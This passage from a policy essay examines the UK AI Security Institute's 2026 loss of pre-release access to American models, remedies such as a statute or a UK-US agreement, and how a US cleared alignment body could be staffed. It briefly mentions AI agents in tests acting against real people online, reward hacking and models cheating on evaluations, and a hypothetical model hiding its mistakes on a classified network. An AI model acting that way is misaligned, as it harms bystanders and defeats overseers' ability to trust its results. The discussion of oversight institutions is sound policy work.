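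A delay of 17 days could make a test too late for the company to fix problems before launch. Suppose a company finishes a model 30 days before launch, AISI needs 14 days to test it, and the company needs another 10 to fix what AISI finds. If AISI starts at once, there are six days to spare. If it has to wait 17 days, it finishes testing the day after launch, and the company has to fix a model that customers are already using.

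### Whether clearances and alliances secure access

Britain had about as strong a claim to American trust as any country could. The two countries have shared intelligence for decades, AISI has staff with Developed Vetting, and a GCHQ official ran it until August. These ties did not keep Mythos 5.1 available to AISI. If Anthropic's statement was accurate, Britain got the same treatment as countries with no intelligence ties to the United States.

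One reason is that a clearance shows only that a person can be trusted with secrets. If the White House feared that AISI's staff might pass a model to an adversary, AISI could have offered to use only people with DV, or to test on American premises. But the senior official's second reason was that the companies were American, which vetting can't change. An unreleased model is also a company's property. British agencies can share their own intelligence with AISI as they choose, but they have no such models to share.

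American officials may also have worried about AISI's security. In July, AISI's tests had let agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models act against real people on the internet. An official who wanted to slow the sharing of new models could have cited the incident, but no report suggests that anyone did, and American companies had allowed similar incidents.

The alliance may still have helped to end the dispute. Governments that talk every day can settle arguments faster, and Narayan credited a long relationship built on trust. If the agencies did intervene, they would be unlikely to have announced it. The best test would be to compare the UK with an ally outside the Five Eyes, such as Japan or France. If that ally's testers waited much longer for the same models, the intelligence relationship probably made a difference. I have found no public record of when the Japanese and French institutes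 received them.

The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which shows that AISI was testing a new American-owned model in October. This is weaker evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI had resumed sharing their models, because Politico's report mentioned only those two companies, and Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London.

### Three remedies and their costs

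Ministers have acknowledged that the present approach might not always be enough (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026). They could adopt three remedies, each of which addresses a different weakness.

#### A statute for the institute

Parliament could pass an Act making AISI a statutory body. The Act could name loss of control and alignment among the institute's duties, protect its right to publish, and require ministers to return to Parliament before closing it. Such an Act would have stopped Kyle from removing bias from the institute's remit by press release.

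Legislation would also make the institute's remit harder to correct. A law written in 2023 might have fixed a list of risks that left out AI agents attacking strangers during a test, which hardly anyone then expected. An independent body might lose its place beside the prime minister, which could make intelligence harder to handle than it is now. The government would also need to find time for a bill, and *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that it was struggling to agree how far AI rules should go. The Act would not remove the institute's dependence on US consent.

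#### A legal right to test

Parliament could instead require developers to let AISI test any frontier model before they offer it in Britain. Some developers might accept this. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published principles for AI legislation in November that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Narayan has promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The bill then before Parliament, on cyber security, would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It deals with the organisations that attackers target, so it would not by itself give AISI access to any models.

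A right to test would be strongest for ordinary commercial models, because a company that refused would lose British customers. It would not have helped with Mythos 5.1 if no organisation outside the United States had the model, because the law would not have applied to a model that nobody was offering in Britain. Even for other models, a company that received conflicting instructions from London and Washington would probably obey Washington, which can shut it down. British customers might then get new models later than customers elsewhere.

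There is also the cost to the relationship, since companies might hand a regulator exactly what the law required and nothing more.

#### An agreement with allies

Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has also called for more international cooperation on testing new models. But Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. If the United States didn't sign, the compact would leave out the developers whose models AISI most needs to see, but a version Trump would accept might not promise anyone access.

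A narrower agreement between Britain and the United States is more promising. The United States could agree that AISI will receive each new model on the same day as American reviewers, perhaps on condition that only cleared staff handle it at first. The Americans would gain a larger team of testers than their own institute can afford. British clearances would also matter most under this arrangement, because the two governments could agree in advance which ones to accept.

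The drawback is that a president could suspend the agreement as quickly as he made it. The US government might also want a say in what AISI publishes. And if only people with SC or DV clearance could use the newest models, most of AISI's alignment researchers would be shut out, although they are best placed to study whether a model is deceptive. Ministers would have to insist that the restriction ends when the American review does.

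Of the three remedies, only this one deals with the cause of the September dispute, so I would try it first. A statute is also worth having, to protect AISI from British ministers.

### Depending less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead think AISI should put more effort into work that does not need privileged access. It could help British firms become trusted testers, with its Inspect software as the common tool, and set requirements for the firms that check AI in power stations and other essential services. It could also lead research into verification, meaning ways to confirm what AI developers are doing, and into ways to trace the actions of AI agents. They argue that a country that is not one of the two AI superpowers is well placed to be an honest broker.

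Parliament would not have to pass a law for this, but ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching its technical staff, and they give research funding as an example of work it should avoid. That advice goes too far, because the Alignment Project, which funds research, is one of the hardest parts of AISI's work for the US government to interrupt. Mathematicians in any country can look for mistakes in a proof without access to an unreleased model.

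Open-weight models also offer AISI some protection against losing access to American models. The best of them trail closed models by only a few months in cyber skills, so even if every American company stopped sharing, AISI could still study roughly what the frontier had been able to do half a year earlier. That would be enough for much research on alignment and safeguards, but a poor basis for warning ministers, because the newest models can do things that older ones cannot. AISI took five months to build the network that it used in the December tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so a team that could test only older models would still have thought the network was secure.

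AISI could make any future loss of access visible with very little effort by publishing a list of frontier models, with the dates each one reached its testers and was released to the public. The list would not need to include any results. In September, people outside government learned about Mythos 5.1 from a letter and about the other models from anonymous officials. With such a list, they could have seen the missing access from a blank date.

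## What a US cleared alignment body could copy

Most companies that build frontier models are under American law, so American officials rarely need another government's consent to test one. The United States also has large intelligence agencies and its own testing institute, but no cleared alignment body, meaning an organisation whose alignment researchers can see classified information and advise the government on it. AISI is the closest working example, although it doesn't require clearance for its ordinary alignment posts.

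### CAISI in late 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It reports to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and has offices in Washington and San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

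CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements, much as AISI does. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes.

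CAISI's formal task, though, is to lead "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump put the National Security Agency (NSA), the American equivalent of GCHQ, at the centre of classified testing. NIST and several other agencies had 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process. The NSA then decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, so they would not show whether a model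 deceives its developers.

Some CAISI staff do need high clearances. When NIST advertised for a specialist in offensive hacking, it required a current TS/SCI clearance because the job needed immediate access to classified intelligence. The specialist would compare what models can do with what real adversaries do, then brief senior officials. AISI's chem-bio scientists do similar work with weapons intelligence, but AISI lets people apply for clearance after it has chosen them.

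Alignment is a small part of CAISI's work. CAISI has six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. The agent security team studies reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and CAISI has also written about models that cheat on evaluations. Both are alignment problems. But none of the teams works on scalable oversight, which AISI's research on debate addresses, and CAISI's remit still directs it to "demonstrable risks".

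CAISI is also short of money, with about $10 million a year. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, said that was not enough and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money separately each year. At the end of September, none of the six teams was hiring.

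### What the White House changed in the autumn

On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The order doesn't require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI's list of tasks under the new name is nearly the same as the one the U.S. Department of Commerce published in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

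Who directs CAISI's staff matters more. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said it had 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's role, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). That would make the report due around the start of February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that Trump's announcement did not explain what powers the group would have.

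Eight days later, news reports described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Cairncross's office reportedly asked American companies in September to hold new models back from AISI. In November, two former officials said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

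CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since.

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes two views of the move towards the White House. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could be right, since an office can gain influence and lose independence at the same time.

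The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Congress was already asking why in August, so the autumn measures can't have started this. However, Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to manage the centre since about April, at the commerce secretary's invitation. "Stopped publishing" is slightly too strong, because NIST has issued CAISI's recommended practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation since the renaming. But test results have become scarce, and the latest assessment that CAISI lists is of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

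### American proposals

Several American groups have proposed ways to bring AI safety expertise closer to national security. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, announced the Frontier Security Institute, which it calls a "translation layer" between AI developers and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allies. The center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) lists the institute's first subjects as how to secure advanced models, how national security staff test and use them, and how AI affects geopolitical stability. Isaac Harris, who runs the institute, spent 23 years in the US Navy and later advised the defence secretary on China and technology security.

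This is a plan for advice, and alignment research is not among the first subjects. The announcement does not mention clearances or AISI. As a private body, the institute would need a government agency or cleared contractor to sponsor it before it could keep classified files of its own.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has published the fullest plan for a government body, written by a policy fellow. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into "CAISI+", with separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. The research would include alignment and control. The director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could put warnings into the President's Daily Brief, a classified intelligence summary. CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275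 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

Much of the set-up cost is for a secure computing centre, cut off from outside networks, where staff could examine a model's weights with little risk of a foreign state stealing them. The memo suggests that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough for this testing, and that CAISI could borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories in the meantime. It cites AISI twice, both times for its funding. The memo sorts staff by function but does not discuss who would need clearance.

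*Building AI surge capacity* (2025), by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, examines how the US government could bring in outside AI experts during a national security crisis. Most Americans with the relevant skills work outside government, at AI companies, universities, non-profits such as Redwood Research, and federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which outside organisations run for the government. Vetting them might take longer than the crisis lasted, so anyone the government expected to call on would need a security clearance beforehand.

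CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, reviewed alignment research for the national security agencies (CNAS 2026). It pointed out that misalignment can arise from training without any adversary, and may get worse as systems become more capable. If this is right, intelligence about hostile states will not help much with alignment theory. A better reason to clear some alignment researchers is that the agencies are starting to use frontier models. The Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, wants an "SI-First" military. If a model on a classified network began to hide its mistakes, only people with clearance could read the records that would show it.

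None of these proposals appears to cite AISI's mix of cleared and uncleared staff as a model. The Biden administration did set up its pre-release tests to mirror institutes in Britain and the EU, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm. But the idea that a cleared alignment body should copy AISI's staffing is an inference from how AISI works, and American officials have not publicly endorsed it.

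### Which features would transfer

| Feature of AISI | US equivalent or obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian home | CAISI is in a civilian standards agency, though the White House is drawing its staff closer | Transfers |
| Clearance by post | One cyber post needed TS/SCI, but every employee must be a US citizen | Transfers with changes |
| Sponsoring newcomers' clearances | NIST asked cyber applicants for a current clearance; a new one takes months | Transfers with changes |
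| Director from an intelligence agency | Easy to arrange, but the NSA already decides which models are covered | Does not transfer |
| Public grants | The National Science Foundation and AI Forge; annual appropriations | Transfers with changes |
| Test reports on named models | CAISI has published them, but rarely now on American models | Transfers with changes |
| Voluntary access to models | More than 40 evaluations; developers under US jurisdiction | Transfers |

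#### Citizens and newcomers

AISI recruits alignment researchers from almost any country because most of them never need clearance. If CAISI divided its posts in the same way, it still couldn't hire foreign researchers, because NIST, its parent agency, requires US citizenship for every job. A Brazilian researcher who could have joined AISI's alignment team in 2023 would normally need five years as a permanent resident before she could apply for US citizenship. If NIST kept its rule, a university or a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) could employ people like her instead. NIST already has a partnership with MITRE, a non-profit that runs several FFRDCs, to set up AI centres.

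Sponsoring newcomers for clearance would help American citizens too. A citizen who has just finished a doctorate in machine learning is unlikely to hold TS/SCI, so NIST's cyber advertisement mostly favoured people who had served in the armed forces or worked for an agency or contractor. That may be sensible for a hacking post, because many good hackers have that kind of background, but few alignment researchers do.

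The terms of the job would make it awkward to sponsor recruits for clearance. NIST could impose a one-year trial period, after which the appointment ends unless officials certify in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. If a clearance took nine months, the recruit would have only three months of classified work to be judged on. It would be fairer to start recruits on unclassified tests and judge them on those. AISI's vetted posts don't offer this, so an American body should improve on British practice here.

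#### The director

I would not copy the appointment of Beaumont, who spent about ten months at AISI. Transformer described him as GCHQ's former AI chief when he was appointed, so it is unclear whether GCHQ had formally lent him. CAISI already works with US agencies through its taskforce, and bringing in an NSA official would give more influence to an agency that both helps set the benchmarks and applies them. The Federation of American Scientists objects to one agency doing both, and suggests that FFRDCs act as independent assessors while cleared officials keep the final decision.

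CAISI also needs a director who stays. Exchanging staff is an easier way to pass on experience. Transformer reported that the UK and US governments agreed in autumn 2025 to exchange staff between AISI and CAISI, though neither institute seems to have said how many people have moved.

#### Grants

The nearest American counterpart to the Alignment Project is AI Forge, run jointly by CAISI, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA (2026) says that the programme will give university researchers access to frontier models and large-scale computing. That would remove a serious obstacle for academics, who otherwise depend on companies' goodwill. In its next phase the programme published a list of critical AI challenges and asked universities for information, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a notice on LessWrong. The people who posted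 it hoped the programme would bring alignment research into government and military systems.

A request for information awards no money, and the research agenda centres on the needs of the defence department, the intelligence agencies and American science. AISI asked a broader question and accepted applicants from anywhere in the world. NSF could run a scheme closer to AISI's, because it has long experience of peer review and no intelligence role, but it seldom funds foreign institutions. NSDD-189, a presidential directive of 1985, states that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that if the government must control some of it, it should do so by classification. An American grantee could cite the directive if an official asked her to hold back a paper.

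To match the Alignment Project, a US body would have to give out much more money than the AI Safety Fund, an industry scheme. The fund gave 11 grantees a little over $5 million in one round, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Alignment Project's £27 million is roughly seven times as much.

#### Reports and access

CAISI published tests of named American models with AISI in 2024, so American law doesn't prevent it from doing so. But nothing obliges it to continue if a new director or the White House objects. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days of a model's release, unless its director certified to the committees that oversee it that the summary would help attackers. AISI has no such duty, and a similar requirement would be worth having in Britain too.

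The US is in a stronger position than the UK to get access. If a company stops cooperating, a British minister can only complain, but the US government can apply pressure in other ways. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. A developer that knows this will think hard before refusing a test. But companies may also see a request from CAISI as a threat and become less frank with its staff.

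The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argued that outside testers can't replace government reviews, partly because they lack security clearances. MeriTalk's article does not mention loss of control, so the bill might give the government strong legal access to models without anyone using it for alignment.

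The bill's prospects are hard to judge. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking another AI bill to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. A body that depends on an annual budget and one president's orders could change direction several times before producing its first good research, so its designers should put its duties into law early.

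### An illustrative body of 100 people

The design below is for a hypothetical US body with 100 staff. Like AISI, it requires clearance only for posts whose work needs it.

| Team | Staff | TS/SCI | Secret | No clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological testing | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyber testing | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss-of-control analysis with the agencies | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Security engineering and computing | 14 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
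| Safeguards red team | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Alignment and control research | 24 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| Grants | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Leadership, publication, legal and support | 16 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| **Total** | **100** | **41** | **10** | **49** |

Four security engineers need TS/SCI clearance because they would run the computers that hold the most sensitive files. The three cleared alignment researchers would spend part of their time helping with classified tests. The 49 people without clearance would still go through the ordinary background check for federal employees.

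The Federation of American Scientists' figures imply a cost of roughly $0.8 million to $1 million a year per technical employee, including computing. With 78 technical staff, this body would cost about $65 million to $80 million a year before grants. The $20 million in Obernolte's bill would pay for a quarter to a third of that. The $100 million he proposed and then withdrew would cover the body and leave $20 million to $35 million for grants, close to the size of the Alignment Project's first round.

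#### If everyone must hold TS/SCI

A security official might prefer to clear all 100 people. The staff could then talk much more freely, and the chem-bio team could take a suspicious result to any of the 24 alignment researchers, not just three. The official would still have to enforce need-to-know, but could grant access to more people. Agencies might also share more with the office if they didn't have to keep track of who was cleared for what.

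The first drawback of requiring TS/SCI clearance for every post is that more posts sit empty. Suppose a fifth of the staff leave each year, a clearance takes nine months, and nobody can start in a TS/SCI post without one. If all 100 posts need TS/SCI, 20 people leave each year and the body has about 15 vacancies at any time. Under the mixed design, about eight of the leavers are in TS/SCI posts, and vetting accounts for about six vacancies. The alignment team, with 24 posts, would have nearly four vacancies if every post needed TS/SCI and less than one under the mixed design. A body that hired mainly from the agencies would wait less, but few of those recruits would know much about alignment.

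Publishing would also become slower. People who get access to SCI sign a lifelong agreement to submit for review anything they plan to publish that contains SCI, or that they have reason to believe derives from it. A theorist who had only read a briefing on adversaries' AI programmes might not need a review for a paper on debate, but a careful one would ask for it anyway, and her co-authors in Texas or Cambridge would have to wait.

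Finally, if everyone had to be cleared, some good candidates would fail vetting or never apply. But if NIST kept its citizenship rule, requiring clearance would exclude no more foreigners than the rule already does. The full advantage of the mixed design therefore depends on changing that rule or moving some of the alignment team to an employer without it.

### One mixed body or two separate ones

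Alternatively, the US could separate the two jobs. Cleared testers would work at CAISI or the NSA, and a public agency such as NSF would fund alignment research with no access to classified information.

The best argument for keeping testing and alignment research in one body is that testers need alignment researchers when a model behaves strangely in a test. AISI's study of why Mythos 5 misbehaved partly supports this, because an outside grantee would first have had to negotiate for the records. But nothing public suggests the records were classified, so the study is good evidence for putting alignment researchers beside testers but weak evidence for giving them clearances. Two separate bodies could get much of the same benefit if the testers had to hand over unclassified records by a fixed date.

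The military's use of AI makes a stronger case for clearance, because an uncleared researcher could not investigate a model that misbehaved on a secret network. Still, that work might need only a few dozen people who understand alignment. They could work for the testing body or the agencies. They could even work part-time, like the JASON science advisers, mostly cleared academics who study particular questions for the government.

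Those who prefer two bodies can point to what happened to CAISI in 2026. If CAISI had employed 24 alignment researchers, they would have worked under three directors in a year, and their senior managers might then have moved to the White House. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. Research that depends on open criticism would suffer early in such a climate, and research funded by NSF grants would be further from it.

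They could still lose funding, though. NSF also depends on the president's budget requests and annual appropriations, and in 2025 the White House proposed cutting its budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut. NSF funds researchers in every state, so many members of Congress have a reason to defend it, whereas CAISI has few supporters outside the AI industry and the committees that oversee it.

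Another argument for separation is that some alignment researchers will not work for an organisation that serves the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. One reply is that the Pentagon will use AI whether or not they help, so by staying away they leave its systems to people who know less about the dangers. This may persuade some Americans, but it doesn't help researchers who can't get a clearance.

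A separate funder might also not know which problems worry the agencies, and its grantees might choose topics that are easy to publish. The Federation of American Scientists has argued for federal spending on AI reliability partly because only 32% of Americans trust AI. A funder that made trust its goal would face the same temptation as AISI's ministers. AI Forge is meant to connect the agencies' priorities with university research, but it is too new to tell whether it works.

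I think two closely linked bodies would be better for the United States for now than a single one. Combining them made sense in Britain because AISI could hire theorists from abroad and ministers mostly left its alignment work alone. An American body would start with neither advantage. Splitting the illustrative design would move 27 people, the 21 uncleared alignment researchers and the six grant staff, to NSF or an FFRDC that could employ foreigners. The other 73, including the three alignment researchers with TS/SCI, would stay with the testers. Three is probably too few once their colleagues work for another employer, so Congress might pay for six or eight and require the testers to send the funder an unclassified list of puzzling results each year. If the funder received that list two years running and paid for no work on anything in it, the link would have failed, and the case for a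 single body would be much stronger.
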